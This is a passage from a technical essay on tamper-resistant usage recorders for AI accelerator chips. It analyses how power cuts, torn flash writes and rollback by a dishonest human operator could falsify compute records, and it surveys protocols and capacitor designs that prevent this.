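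Frequent restarts would be a problem for two of Petrie's alternative blocks. One uses one of its 2,000 antifuse bits per licence. Daily licences would use 1,826 bits over five years, leaving enough for about 35 restarts a year. The other uses no cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the licensing authority, and each licence reveals 50 of them. Petrie allows for roughly 100 licences in five years, "assuming the chips are not frequently reset". In the worst case, those 100 licences reveal half the secret, and an attacker who can try one guess a second would need about a year to forge a licence.

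Restarts could shorten that year considerably. In the worst case, another 50 licences would reveal three quarters of the secret. The attacker would then need about 2¹²·⁵ guesses by Petrie's method, and these would take less than two hours. The authority could refuse to issue so many licences, but then an honest operator with an unreliable power supply would have chips that don't work.

### What crashes cost honest operators

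After a crash, all these designs charge honest operators for work they never did, and longer reservations make the overcharge larger. A crash at a random moment wastes half a reservation on average, or 30 seconds of work for the example chip with 60-second reservations. Lablup found that each abnormal stop already meant repeating an average of 0.98 hours of training, so the overcharge would add less than 1% to the loss. With 26-minute reservations, it would add about 22%.

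The overstatement would also be small compared with the legal thresholds. If ten thousand of the example chips lost power at once, 60-second reservations would overstate their work by at most 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.006% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. With 26-minute reservations, the maximum would be about 0.16%.

A faulty chip that keeps crashing is a more serious problem. If it restarts in five minutes and fails as soon as it begins work, it uses up about 12 reservations an hour. It is then charged for about 12 minutes of work an hour if each reservation covers 60 seconds, or more than five hours if each covers 26 minutes.

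The designer can reduce this overcount in two ways. The recorder can wait for the first piece of work before making a reservation, so a crash during start-up adds nothing to the record, much as a TPM counter doesn't jump a second time if it hasn't been used. It can also start each session with a 1-second reservation and double it each time up to 32 seconds, then use 60-second reservations from then on. Each reservation is then at most one second longer than the work already done in that session, so a crash can't add more than that to the record. This requires at most five extra writes per start.

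O'Gara and colleagues suggest using a backup capacitor to save the count when power fails. This would also help honest operators, because the recorder would have time to store the exact amount of work done, as in an orderly shutdown. In a design that saves the count after the work, the capacitor protects the verifier, so a cheating operator has a reason to disable it. If work is instead recorded before it runs, an operator who disables the capacitor gains nothing, since a power cut can then only leave the record showing more work than was done.

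The objection seems weak when reservations last a minute or less, especially as the same rule removes the reward for deliberately cutting power. It is much stronger when licences last for days, because a user can lose more in one failure than the interrupted work was worth.

### Holding results until the record is durable

Another design avoids charging for lost work. The chip holds its results behind a gate, which the recorder opens only after saving the updated count durably. If the power fails before then, the chip loses both the results and the update to the count. The record omits that work, but the operator never receives the results.

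The main drawback is delay. If the recorder updates the count once a minute, a user may have to wait a minute for an answer. Training is a harder case, because the chips in a cluster exchange data many times in each training step, and every exchange takes results off a chip. At the speed of the TPMs that Parno and colleagues tested, a durable write before each exchange would add tens of milliseconds and soon wear out the memory. Moving the gate to the edge of the cluster would let the chips exchange data freely, but the operator could then cut power to one chip after its results had reached another. The gate would therefore have to check that every chip that contributed to a result had a durable count.

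The operator may also learn something about the result before the gate opens. Parno and colleagues considered a similar method, in which a protected program hands over its new state and its answer in encrypted form, then decrypts the answer only after durable memory contains a hash of both. They rejected it partly because it was slow, but mainly because the attacker can see how long the program took and how large the encrypted result is. If these clues reveal that a password guess was wrong, the attacker can abandon the request before the program records it, and so keep guessing without limit.

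The operator of an AI chip also writes the program, and could make the chip draw more power whenever the answer is yes. This signal could carry far too little information to extract a large trained model, but it might be enough for a search through millions of candidates where the operator only needs to know which one succeeded. Holding back results is therefore probably more effective for training than for searches with short answers.

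Parno and colleagues instead kept a summary of the program's past requests in durable memory. After a crash, the program may repeat only the request it was already handling, so the attacker can't use the crash to try a different one. Reservations also prevent the operator from learning anything without being charged, because the charge is in durable memory before the chip starts the work.

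## Keeping the counter and the log in agreement

For each reservation, the recorder raises a durable number on the chip and adds an entry to the log, which will probably be on the operator's disk. If that number is a monotonic counter, the recorder can use it to detect a log that the operator has shortened or replaced with an older copy.

The recorder can't update the counter and the log in one step, because the counter and the disk that holds the log are separate devices and the operator's software carries data between them. The operator can cut the power after one has changed but before the other has.

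### Both simple orders fail

Suppose the counter stands at 7, the log ends with entry 7, and the recorder is about to add entry 8. It could raise the counter first:

1. The counter goes from 7 to 8.
2. The power fails before entry 8 reaches the disk.
3. After the restart, the recorder finds the counter at 8 and a log that ends at 7, and rejects the log.

The operator has no entry 8 to provide, so the chip stays unusable. Parno and colleagues describe the same failure in programs that store a counter value with their saved state.

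Writing the entry first avoids this, but it lets the operator collect spare entries:

1. The chip sits idle for a minute. The recorder writes an entry 8 that shows no work, and the operator copies it and cuts the power before the counter moves.
2. After the restart, the counter is still at 7, so the recorder continues from entry 7. The chip works hard for a minute, and the recorder writes a different entry 8 and raises the counter to 8.
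3. The operator cuts the power again and puts the idle entry in place of the busy one.
4. The recorder finds the counter at 8 and a genuine entry 8, and carries on.

The record of the busy minute is gone, even though the recorder had finished both writes. The operator can repeat step 1 to collect any number of entries numbered 8 with different contents, and the recorder will accept any of them once the counter reaches 8.

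This hides slightly less work than cutting the power before each update. Each swap requires one idle interval and two restarts, and hides at most two intervals of work: the one in the replaced entry and the unfinished one after it. The hidden share is therefore at most 2*T* / (3*T* + 2*D*), where *T* is the recording interval and *D* the restart time. For the example chip, this is about 15%, compared with 17% for plain power cuts.

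The greater harm is that the operator could change a finished entry, for example by replacing one that recorded a crash with one that didn't.

### Repeating only the same request

Memoir, Parno and colleagues' system, keeps a summary of a program's whole history in protected memory. If *r*ₙ is the program's *n*th request, the summary starts at *s*₀ = 0 and grows by

*s*ₙ = H(*s*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ),

where H is a hash function and ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. The protected memory holds only the latest summary. A request then takes four steps:

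1. Ordinary software, which the program does not trust, saves the program's latest state and the new request to disk.
2. The protected program checks that the state matches the summary, then replaces the summary with the next one.
3. The program carries out the request.
4. It returns the answer and its new state, in encrypted form, for the software to save.

If the power fails after step 2 of request 8, the disk holds state 7 and request 8, and the protected memory holds *s*₈. The program computes H(*s*₇ ‖ *r*₈), finds that it equals *s*₈, and carries out the request again. It refuses any other request, because the hash would differ. The untrusted software can always recover from a crash if it carried out step 1 correctly, and failing to do so harms only its owner.

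Repeating a request is safe only if the program gives the same answer each time. Parno and colleagues therefore require the program to be deterministic. The request must include any clock time the program needs, and random numbers come from a generator whose seed is part of the saved state.

A recorder can't repeat the AI computation after a power cut, but it only needs to write the entry again. Given the request "add an amount of work *w*₈ to the log", the recorder would send *w*₈ to the disk, update the summary and then issue entry 8. After a cut, it could issue entry 8 again, but only with the same *w*₈. A cut before the summary changes would still erase that work from the record, so a designer who also wants to remove the unrecorded window needs to combine this protocol with reservations.

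Parno and colleagues measured how long this takes on a desktop PC, using a test program that did nothing. Launching the protected program took about 50 milliseconds. Encrypting its state and protecting it from alteration added 7 milliseconds, and protecting it from rollback added another 76. Saving the request to disk took 43 of those 76 milliseconds, and writing the summary to the security chip, a TPM, took 33. Such a pause once a minute would barely slow an accelerator. Wear is a bigger problem, as it is for 60-second reservations. The same 27 memory locations would take up 864 bytes with 32-byte hashes.

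One summary can protect several logs, such as a separate log for each customer. In an extension that Parno and colleagues designed but did not build, a managing program keeps a table of how many requests each other program has handled. Only the managing program's summary needs protected memory.

### Avoiding durable writes with backup power

Parno and colleagues also designed a version, Memoir-Opt, that rarely writes to durable memory. It keeps part of the summary in a volatile TPM register that software can't set freely. A reboot sets the register to zero, and each update replaces its contents with a hash of the old contents and a new value. A shutdown routine folds the register into the durable part of the summary before the power goes off.

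This version needs only two durable writes per boot. Parno and colleagues estimate that a TPM would last more than 136 years at that rate. Each request is only 17 milliseconds faster, because reading and updating the register takes up 16 of the 33 milliseconds saved.

The shutdown routine needs power to run, so the computer must have a backup supply that warns it of an outage. An attacker who disconnects the backup supply could otherwise reset the register to zero and present the state from the last start as current. Two additions prevent this:

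- The program sets a "guard bit" in durable memory at the first request after a start, and the shutdown routine clears it. If the program finds the guard bit set and the register at zero, it knows that the routine didn't run, and it stops.
- Each update of the register includes a secret that only the program has. Without the secret, an attacker could reset the register and then feed it earlier requests until it matched an old state.

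Disconnecting the backup supply doesn't let an operator roll back the state, but if an honest operator's backup battery fails, the program will no longer run. That would be a serious problem on an expensive accelerator. Parno and colleagues built Memoir-Opt without installing the routine that would run at an unexpected shutdown, so their measurements don't show how reliably that routine works.

The Memoir paper also suggests adding a small, fast memory to the TPM to hold the summary, with a capacitor that stores enough energy to copy the summary to durable memory when the power fails. This would make Memoir-Opt's complications unnecessary, and the durable memory would wear with each shutdown instead of each request. O'Gara and colleagues' proposed capacitor for AI chips would serve the same purpose, and it can be very small if it only has to provide enough energy to save one hash.

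### Raising the counter twice after a crash

A plain counter can also work if the recorder writes each entry before raising the counter and takes extra steps after a crash. In *Ariadne*, a 2016 protocol by Strackx and Piessens, a program normally stores its next state and then raises the counter. After a crash, it does both steps twice before anything else. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Ariadne paper proved that this double increment is necessary.

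The counter example shows why one increment is too few. Suppose the recorder writes a crash note into the log after every unclean shutdown, and raises the counter only once before the chip resumes work:

1. With the counter at 7, the recorder writes an ordinary entry 8. The operator copies it and cuts the power before the counter moves.
2. At the restart, the recorder writes a crash note as entry 8, raises the counter to 8 and lets the chip work.
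3. The operator saves the results, cuts the power before the next update, and presents the ordinary entry 8 from step 1.

The recorder accepts this entry because its number matches the counter. The crash note from step 2 is gone, along with any sign that the chip worked after it. The recorder will write a new crash note as entry 9, but the log will then show one crash instead of two. An operator who repeats the procedure can hide every other crash.

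With a double increment, the recorder writes crash notes as entries 8 and 9, raises the counter after each, and only then lets the chip work. The ordinary entry 8 no longer matches the counter, which is now at 9. The operator can't have collected a spare entry 9, because the recorder writes an entry 9 only while the counter is at 8, and the counter first reached 8 during this restart. A single increment would leave the counter at 8, a number the recorder may already have used before the crash.

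The power can also fail between the two increments. The counter is then at 8, and the operator can present either the crash note or the ordinary entry 8. In either case, the recorder starts the procedure again and writes entries 9 and 10. The operator can therefore erase the note of a failed restart, but the chip did no work during that restart. The recorder must also not sign any reading for a verifier until the second increment is complete, or two verifiers could see different versions of entry 8.

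Every number after the restart is new, so each ordinary entry needs only one increment. Each crash adds two durable writes, which take negligible time compared with a restart that lasts minutes.

### Applying the double increment to an audit log

Burke and colleagues use the double increment in REBOUND, a system that protects the software and data of cloud applications. REBOUND is closer to a usage record than Memoir is, because it keeps an audit log of every change. A trusted program called the reference monitor makes each change as follows:

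1. It adds an intent entry to the audit log.
2. It checks that the change is allowed, and adds the new versions to a catalogue.
3. It adds a completion entry to the log.
4. It combines the hashes of the log, the catalogue and a list of saved snapshots into a single hash, and signs this together with the next counter value.
5. It saves the signed hash to disk and raises the counter.

The signed hash covers all three structures, so an attacker can't combine a new catalogue with an old log. If a crash interrupts the change, the previous signed hash still applies. The monitor then picks a state to recover from and raises the counter by two, which invalidates anything it had prepared for the next counter value.

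Picking that state may be difficult. The disk might hold several candidates, none, or one that is ahead of or behind the counter. Burke and colleagues leave the choice to administrators, and leave the rules for making it to future work. That is reasonable for a company protecting itself from its cloud provider. But the administrator of an AI chip probably works for the operator, so a recorder would need a fixed rule that the operator can't influence.

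REBOUND could be more useful as a model for recovering chips that reject their own logs. It lets an authorised person return to an old version by adding a new entry that points to that version and records who asked for the rollback and why. The earlier entries remain. A regulator could recover a chip in the same way, by signing an entry 9 that declares entry 8 missing. This would be safer than an override that makes the recorder accept a short log with no record of the gap.

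The current software is too slow for frequent entries. Updating one object took up to 400 milliseconds with an empty history, and operations took half a second to a second once the history held about 2,700 items. Burke and colleagues blame much of this on the software library they used, and cite an earlier system that needs about 40 milliseconds. A delay of a full second would hardly matter for hourly entries, but it would rule out an entry every second.

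### Two-phase commit

Distributed databases often use two-phase commit to keep their machines in agreement. A coordinator sends every machine a request to prepare a change and report whether it succeeded. If all of them succeed, the coordinator sends a command to make the change final. For a usage record, the recorder would prepare entry 8, the disk would save it, and the recorder would then raise the counter.

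Parno and colleagues object that the protocol trusts the coordinator, which in their setting is software the attacker controls. The variant they rejected, which keeps answers encrypted until the change is final, still lets an attacker abandon any request that seems to have gone badly. It also needs two program launches, a durable write and a call to the TPM's slow random-number generator for each request.

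This objection matters less for a recorder that uses reservations. A prepared entry contains only a fixed charge for work that hasn't started, so the operator learns nothing by waiting and gains nothing by abandoning it. The recorder could also act as coordinator. It would still depend on the operator's software to confirm that the disk had saved the entry, but a false confirmation would only leave the operator with a log that the chip rejects.

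However, an honest operator's disk may also confirm a write falsely, because many disks report a write as finished while the data is still in volatile memory, where a power cut erases it. If the recorder raises its counter after such a report and the power then fails, the counter can be at 8 with no entry 8 in the log, even though the recorder used the safer order.

### Keeping a number, a hash or the whole entry

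The designer can also store the hash of the latest entry on the chip. The recorder then accepts only the entry with that hash and rejects spare entries with the same number. After an interrupted update, the old hash still matches entry 7, so the recorder can continue from there without a double increment.

Usage entries are small enough for the chip to keep the latest one in full. An entry's position, amount of work and previous hash take about 48 bytes, and the recorder can recompute the rest with its key. The recorder would save the entry on the chip first and then copy it to the disk. If the power failed in between, it would copy the same entry again after the restart. Keeping the last ten entries would take 480 bytes and protect against a disk losing several recent writes. Parno and colleagues mention a precedent in TrInc, a proposed trusted counter for networked computers, which keeps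 a queue of its recent signed statements in case a crash loses them.

| Kept on the chip | Spare entries with the same number | Entry missing from the disk | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | Accepted | Chip rejects its log | 8 bytes |
| A number, raised twice after a crash | Rejected once work resumes | Chip rejects its log | 8 bytes |
| The latest hash | Rejected | Chip rejects its log | 32 bytes |
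| The latest entry | Rejected | Recorder writes it again | 48 bytes |

These sizes are for memory that the recorder can rewrite. In one-way memory, a counter needs less space than a hash because each step can use a single bit. The roughly 2,000 antifuse bits in Petrie's off-switch design would allow about 2,000 steps but could hold only seven 256-bit hashes. One entry a day for five years would use about 1,825 of those bits, leaving enough for about 17 crashes a year if each crash used two increments.

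Reservations also make spare entries less useful to the operator. If entry 8 only states that the total rises by a fixed amount, the recorder will write an identical entry 8 after every interrupted attempt, so the operator has no different versions to choose from. This protection fails if entries contain the time or note a crash, because an entry written before the power cut will differ from one written after it. A recorder that logs its own crashes should therefore keep the latest hash or entry on the chip, or use the double increment if it has room only for a number.

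Keeping the whole entry seems the best choice for an accelerator with rewritable protected memory, because it prevents both failures and needs very little space. However, the recorder must write 48 bytes without interruption, whereas a number may fit into a single write. No one appears to have built such a recorder for an AI chip.

### Formal proofs and their assumptions

Parno and colleagues proved that Memoir prevents rollback, and had a computer program check every step. The proofs use TLA+, a language for describing a system by its possible state changes. They contain 74 named theorems and 5,816 steps, and with the specifications they fill a 390-page report.

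The proofs compare two descriptions of the system. In the simpler, ideal one, each request starts from the state that the previous request left. The detailed one includes the disk, the working memory and the TPM's durable memory. Its steps include a restart that clears the working memory and an attack that fills it with almost any values the attacker chooses. The attacker can reuse old authentication tags but can't forge new ones. Parno and colleagues proved that every sequence of steps in the detailed description matches a permitted sequence in the ideal one. They then proved that Memoir-Opt behaves like the basic version.

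The proofs are strong evidence that the order of the steps is right, since they cover restarts at any point between steps. They don't cover a power cut halfway through updating the durable memory, because they treat that update as part of a single step. They also show only that the program never continues from a wrong state, not that it can always continue, which matters just as much to an honest operator.

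The proofs cover Memoir's design but not the C code of its protected library, which is roughly 1,800 lines excluding borrowed cryptographic code. Parno and colleagues assume that the protected code is correct and that attackers can't read the computer's memory or processor registers directly. Burke and colleagues give only an informal argument for REBOUND, and they also assume that the hardware counter can never be lowered or reset.

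### The same problem inside the memory

Encrypted non-volatile memory has its own version of the problem. A common method gives every block of data a counter, which rises each time the block changes. The memory controller uses a secret key *K* to compute a string of seemingly random bits from the counter and the block's address, and combines this string with the data:

ciphertext = data ⊕ E(*K*, address, counter).

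The symbol ⊕ means flipping each bit of the data where the string has a one. To read the data, the controller must recompute the same string, which requires the same counter value. If the power fails after the new data is durable but before the new counter is, the controller computes the wrong string and the data comes out as noise. The same happens to the old data if only the counter has changed.

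The controller therefore has to make the data and its counter durable together. It can store them side by side in one write, or hold both in a small queue with enough backup energy to finish writing them. It must also avoid returning to an old counter value after a crash, because that could encrypt two blocks with the same string. Anyone who combined the two ciphertexts could then cancel the string out and learn about the data. Skipping the counter ahead after a crash, as TPM counters do, prevents this reuse. A designer who puts a usage record in encrypted memory has to check how the controller handles both cases, because otherwise a power cut could make the record unreadable even if the recorder did everything in the right order.

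A recorder may also receive a false report about whether a write succeeded. Many phones and tablets keep sensitive values in a replay-protected memory block, a small area of flash storage that checks the authenticity of each command. Western Digital's *Replay Attack Vulnerabilities in RPMB Protocol Applications* (2020) disclosed that the protocol doesn't ensure that write requests and responses are new rather than replayed. *Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB) protocol does not adequately defend against replay* (Hatleback, 2020) explains that an attacker with physical access can replay an old failure message, so that the trusted component treats a successful write as failed. The attacker can also make the memory hold authentic data other than what the component expects.

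A false failure message could again produce duplicate entries in a usage record. If the recorder received one for entry 8 and then prepared a different entry 8, the operator would have two genuine write commands to choose from. After any reported failure, the recorder should read the memory back, including a new random number in the request so that the operator can't substitute an old reply. If the result is still unclear, the write may have succeeded, so the recorder should retry only with the identical entry.

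## Power loss in the middle of a memory write

The protocols for keeping a counter and a log in agreement assume that each write to memory either completes or doesn't happen at all. Real memory takes time to change, so a power cut during a write can leave neither the old value nor the new one reliably stored. This is called a torn write, and it can damage the record whether the chip stores a number, a hash or a whole entry. Ordering the writes carefully does not prevent it, because the damage happens within a single write.

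### How flash memory changes a value

Flash memory stores bits as charge trapped in cells. An erased cell reads as 1. Programming pushes electrons into the cell until it reads as 0, and only an erase can turn it back into a 1. The chip programs one page at a time, usually several kilobytes, but erases a whole block of pages. *Experimental Study on System-Level Performance Impact of Read Disturbance in Modern SSDs* (2026) gives typical times of 400 microseconds to program and 3.5 milliseconds to erase, at more than 20 volts.

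To change a stored count from 7 to 8, a recorder therefore has to erase the four binary digits 0111 to 1111, then program them to 1000. If the power fails between these steps, the stored count reads as 15 and the old count is lost. In memory whose erased cells read as 0, the count would read as zero.

Each step is also gradual. The chip moves some charge, checks the cells, and repeats until they all pass. A power cut during this process can leave a cell's charge close to the level that separates a 0 from a 1. Small changes in temperature or supply voltage may then make the same cell read as 0 at one startup and 1 at the next. *True2F* (2018), a design for login tokens that plug into a computer, treats every bit touched by an interrupted write or erase as indeterminate.

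*Patchlings* (2026), a system for updating software in car microcontrollers, distinguishes a "dirty" write, in which power fails during the write itself, from an "incomplete" one, in which power fails between two writes in an update. After a dirty write, the flash controller's error-correcting code usually detects the damage and blocks the read. After an incomplete write, the data reads normally even though part of it is missing. A recorder therefore has to handle both unreadable records and readable ones that are only partly updated.

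In 2021 the security firm Quarkslab reported that interrupted writes could defeat the protected counters in some contactless cards, a flaw listed as CVE-2021-33881.

### Power-cut experiments on flash chips

Tseng, Grupp and colleagues (2010), in *Characterizing Flash Memory for Power Failure*, tested 12 flash chips, six that stored one bit per cell and six that stored two or more. They started a program or erase operation, cut the power after a set delay, and counted the wrong bits. Their circuit cut the power in under five microseconds.

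The error rate had plateaus and sudden spikes rather than falling steadily the longer an operation had run before the power cut. A block whose erase was interrupted long before it would normally have finished could read as all 1s, yet fail to store new data correctly. A recorder that finds an apparently empty block after a crash should therefore erase it again before using it.

A torn write can also damage data that was already stored. When a cell holds two bits, they usually belong to different pages, so programming the later page changes cells that already hold the earlier one. For *Underpowering NAND Flash* (2013), Tseng, Grupp and Swanson lowered the supply voltage of five chips with two-bit cells during operations. On one chip, a drop to 1.8 volts while it programmed the later page corrupted a quarter of the bits in the earlier page. They note that a full power failure can corrupt half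 of the earlier page's bits.

A half-programmed page may also get worse as nearby pages are read. Reading one page slightly disturbs its neighbours, which normally causes errors only after several million reads. About 1,000 reads can be enough for half-programmed pages, according to *Understanding the impact of power loss on flash memory*, by Tseng, Grupp and Swanson, as cited in *Reliability Analysis of SSDs Under Power Fault* (Zheng, Tucek and colleagues, 2016). Zheng and colleagues looked for this effect in complete drives and did not find it.

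These results favour storing the usage record in cells that hold one bit each. On a chip with two-bit cells, the recorder could leave the later page of each pair empty. A white paper by the memory manufacturer Micron describes the lower page of each pair as easier and faster to program. This would halve the capacity of that area, which hardly matters for a record of a few kilobytes.

### Power-cut experiments on complete drives

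If the log is on a solid-state drive (SSD), what survives a power cut depends on the drive's own software. Zheng and colleagues tested 17 SSDs from six manufacturers. Several threads wrote labelled records to random places on each drive while a separate circuit cut the drive's power at a random moment. The test program counted a write as finished only after telling the drive to flush the data.

After more than 3,000 power cuts in total, 14 of the 17 drives had lost or damaged data that should have survived. One stopped working after 136 cuts, and another lost access to a third of its contents after eight. Three drives returned random bit errors, although two of them used error-correcting codes. Nine drives lost some writes but kept later ones. In a usage record, this could remove entry 498 and leave entries 499 and 500, which would look like deliberate deletion.

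Zheng and colleagues also mention that some drives hide an interrupted write by returning the page's old contents. This is reasonable for ordinary files, but a recorder that kept its only counter on such a drive could read back an old but genuine value without any attack by the operator.

Five of the drives had some form of backup power, but two of these still failed. One lost writes out of order, and the other returned bit errors and partly written records. The remaining three, all from the same manufacturer, were the only drives to pass every test. Backup power therefore seems to help, but having it does not prove that a drive is safe.

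In normal use, power rarely disappears in microseconds. In *Investigating Power Outage Effects on Reliability of Solid-State Drives*, Ahmadian, Taheri and colleagues (2018) switched off an ordinary power supply and let its capacitors drain. With one SSD attached, the voltage fell from 5 to 4.5 volts in about 40 milliseconds, at which point the computer lost contact with the drive. The voltage took about 900 milliseconds to reach zero. The six drives they tested could still lose data up to 700 milliseconds after reporting a write as complete.

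If the recorder makes one entry a minute, at most one entry can fall within those 700 milliseconds, so keeping the last ten entries on the chip would be ample protection. Those ten entries would not help if the drive lost a third of its contents, so an honest operator should store the log on at least two drives, preferably with separate power supplies. The drives in these studies date mostly from 2009 to 2015, and newer ones may behave better or worse.

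### Alternating slots

The usual defence against torn writes is never to overwrite the only good copy. The recorder keeps two slots, each with room for a sequence number, the record itself and a checksum, a short value computed from the other two. Suppose slot A holds number 7 and slot B holds number 6. An update then takes four steps:

1. The recorder erases slot B.
2. It programs number 8, the new record and a checksum into slot B.
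3. It reads slot B back and recomputes the checksum.
4. If the checksum matches, it treats number 8 as durable and will use slot A for the next update.

Each time it starts, the recorder reads both slots, ignores any with a wrong checksum, and uses the one with the higher number. A power cut during step 1 or 2 leaves slot A untouched. The slots must be in different erase blocks and share no cells, or an interrupted write to one could damage the other.

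The checksum has to be long enough that an operator who repeatedly tears writes is unlikely to get a corrupted record accepted. Tearing one write every five minutes for five years gives the operator about 526,000 attempts. If each torn slot held random bits, about eight would pass a 16-bit checksum. With a 32-bit checksum, the chance of even one passing would be about 0.01%.

### Rewriting a doubtful value

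A checksum doesn't protect against cells that read differently each time. Suppose the power fails near the end of step 2, leaving a few cells in slot B barely programmed. At the next start, the cells happen to read correctly, so the recorder resumes from number 8 and lets the chip work. At the start after that, they read wrongly, and the recorder falls back to number 7. The work done under number 8 is now missing from the record.

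If the recorder reserves numbers in advance, either number would have been correct right after the first cut, because no work had yet started under number 8. The mistake was to let the chip work before making sure that number 8 would last. After an unclean shutdown, the recorder should therefore write a fresh copy of the value it has chosen before the chip resumes work.

Two slots are too few for this. If slot B is doubtful and the recorder erases slot A to make the copy, another power cut could destroy both. A third slot solves this, together with a completion mark that the recorder programs separately after each slot passes its check. Even a faint mark proves that the write of the record itself had finished. After an unclean shutdown, the recorder would then:

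1. choose the readable slot with the highest number;
2. copy its contents to a spare slot under a higher number, without touching the newest slot that has a completion mark;
3. check the copy and program its completion mark;
4. erase every slot without a mark, in case its contents become readable again later;
5. let the chip work.

If the power fails during this procedure, the recorder starts it again. *Patchlings* also allows for interrupted recovery by checking at each start whether its recovery area already contains data. Only step 5 lets the operator do any work, so the operator gains nothing by repeatedly cutting the power during the earlier steps.

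### Counters that an interrupted write cannot lower

A designer can also make torn writes less harmful by changing how numbers are encoded. In ordinary binary, moving from 7 to 8 changes all four digits (0111 to 1000), so a partial update can produce a very different number. In a unary counter, the recorder adds one mark for each step and never removes any, so an interrupted eighth mark can only read as 7 or 8. O'Gara and colleagues suggest counting rare events, such as licence activations, this way by burning fuses in sequence.

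Flash can do the same thing between erases, because programming turns 1s into 0s without an erase. Each time it starts, the recorder should program the last visible mark again, so that a faint mark can't disappear later. If the chip doesn't allow programming the same mark twice, the recorder can program the next one instead and accept overcounting by one step.

A purely unary counter takes up too much space for large numbers, but the recorder can combine it with a binary one. It stores a binary base number in the alternating slots and gets the total by adding the number of marks in a strip of, say, 1,000 places. When the strip is full, the recorder prepares an empty strip in another block, then writes a new base that is 1,000 higher and points to the new strip. Until that write is durable, the old base and the full strip still give the correct total. Afterwards the recorder ignores the old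 strip, so a power cut while erasing it doesn't affect the total.

Each mark takes up the smallest unit the chip can program, which might be a few bytes in a microcontroller, whereas Micron gives 4 to 16 kilobytes for the kind of flash used in drives. With eight-byte units, a strip of 1,000 marks takes up 8 kilobytes. The combination also reduces wear, because the recorder erases a strip once every 1,000 steps instead of erasing a slot at every step.

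*True2F* sets a similar goal for its login tokens. If a user pulls the token out during a login, its counter must remain usable, and the next value it shows to any website must be higher than the last. A usage record needs the same guarantee. Safe encoding provides it for a counter but not for a hash, because any error in a hash makes it unusable. A recorder that stores a hash therefore still needs the alternating slots.

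### Detecting a falling voltage

The recorder can prevent many torn writes by not starting a write when the power is failing. A small circuit compares the supply voltage with a threshold. If the voltage drops below the threshold, the recorder stops the accelerator, takes the final count and finishes any write in progress.

The threshold has to be higher than the lowest voltage at which the memory works. The five chips in *Underpowering NAND Flash* had datasheet ranges starting at 2.7 volts. One still programmed correctly at 2.1 volts, up to 20% more slowly, but a write could fail completely at 1.9 volts. Reads needed more voltage than writes, and two chips could not read safely at any voltage below the datasheet range. A designer should therefore treat the datasheet minimum as that lowest voltage, even if some chips work below it.

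A brief power dip can be as harmful as a full outage, because the chip may continue with a write that has already gone wrong. After any dip below the threshold, the recorder should treat the latest write as doubtful and repeat it. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest filtering the power supply to the secure memory to smooth out short disturbances.

The 40 milliseconds that Ahmadian and colleagues measured would give a recorder plenty of time to react. But an operator can put a fast switch next to the chip, as the researchers did in the other experiments, and leave the recorder almost no time. So early detection only works reliably if the recorder has its own energy supply.

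### How much energy a recorder needs

A capacitor of capacitance *C*, charged to voltage *V*, stores ½*CV*². The recorder can't use all of this, because its circuits stop working when the voltage falls too low. If the capacitor starts at *V*₁ and the recorder stops at *V*₂, the usable energy is

*E* = ½*C*(*V*₁² − *V*₂²).

Suppose the recorder draws 50 milliwatts and needs 10 milliseconds to save its state, using 0.5 millijoules. A capacitor that discharges from 3.3 to 2.0 volts needs about 145 microfarads to supply that energy. If the voltage can fall only to the datasheet minimum of 2.7 volts, less of the stored energy is usable, and the capacitor needs about 278 microfarads.

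Measured flash times can replace the assumed 10 milliseconds. *Underpowering NAND Flash* gives up to 2 milliseconds for a program operation and up to 4 milliseconds for an erase. The 50-milliwatt power figure is still an assumption.

| Task after the power fails | Time | Energy at 50 mW | Capacitor, 3.3 V to 2.7 V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program a slot erased in advance | 2 ms | 0.1 mJ | 56 µF |
| Erase a slot, then program it | 6 ms | 0.3 mJ | 167 µF |
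| Assumed task with some margin | 10 ms | 0.5 mJ | 278 µF |

Erasing the next slot in advance cuts the energy needed by two thirds. The designer should still allow some margin for the final calculations and for the capacitor's ageing.

The accelerator can stop when the power fails. Keeping a 700-watt accelerator running for the same 10 milliseconds would take 7 joules, 14,000 times as much as the recorder needs. The capacitor must supply only the recorder, for example through a diode that blocks current from flowing back to the rest of the board, because the accelerator would use up 0.5 millijoules in less than a microsecond.

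An operator could also cut the power again before the capacitor has recharged. Zheng and colleagues report that the large capacitors in SSDs usually take up to a minute to charge, and that a well-designed drive works more cautiously until then. The recorder's capacitor is much smaller and would charge in about 0.09 seconds at 10 milliamps. The recorder can therefore wait for a full charge before letting the accelerator start, without noticeably delaying a restart that takes minutes.

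### Battery-backed buffers in processor research

Processor designers use stored energy in a similar way. A processor normally has to write data to non-volatile memory before the data counts as durable. If a battery or capacitor can power that write after a crash, the data counts as durable as soon as it enters a protected buffer on the chip.

Intel's version of this idea, eADR, saves the entire contents of the processor's caches. A research design called BBB saves only a small buffer beside each core. In *SecPB*, Freij, Zhou and Solihin add encryption and protection against altered or replayed data. They simulated a processor running 18 benchmark programs and estimated the energy store needed in the worst case.

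| Design | Capacitor volume per core | Slowdown compared with BBB |
|---|---|---|
| BBB, no security | 0.07 mm³ | none |
| SecPB, security calculations done immediately | 0.28 mm³ | 118% |
| SecPB, security calculations postponed | 4.89 mm³ | 1.3% |
| eADR, no security | 149 mm³ | not given |
| eADR with security | 3,706 mm³ | not given |

Postponing the security calculations makes the processor much faster, but the capacitor must then power them after a crash. A usage recorder makes so few entries that it can do these calculations immediately without slowing down much. Using reservations, it can prepare and authenticate each entry before the work starts, so it only has to save the exact amount of work when the power fails.

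The volumes in the table imply that a capacitor stores about 0.36 millijoules per cubic millimetre. At that density, a capacitor would need about 1.4 mm³ to store the recorder's 0.5 millijoules and about 19,000 mm³ to store the accelerator's 7 joules. Thin-film lithium batteries would be about a hundred times smaller, according to *SecPB*.

The recorder might need even less energy with phase-change memory. *SecPB* assumes that each byte takes about 12 nanojoules to move from the buffer to this memory and 79 nanojoules to authenticate. A 48-byte usage entry would take about 4.4 microjoules, less than 1% of the 0.5 millijoules assumed for flash. These are estimates from simulations, and they leave out the power that the recorder's other circuits would draw.

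Some designs protect an amount of data closer to what a recorder needs. *Mapi-Pro* (2023) copies a microcontroller's registers and working memory to a 3-kilobyte region of non-volatile memory when power fails. *Bonsai Merkle Forests* (2021), by Freij, Zhou and Solihin, uses 4 kilobytes of non-volatile or battery-backed memory on the processor to hold integrity data. That is enough space for 85 usage entries of 48 bytes each. *From Ideal to Practice* (2023) points out that eADR also saves the counters that encrypted memory needs after a crash.

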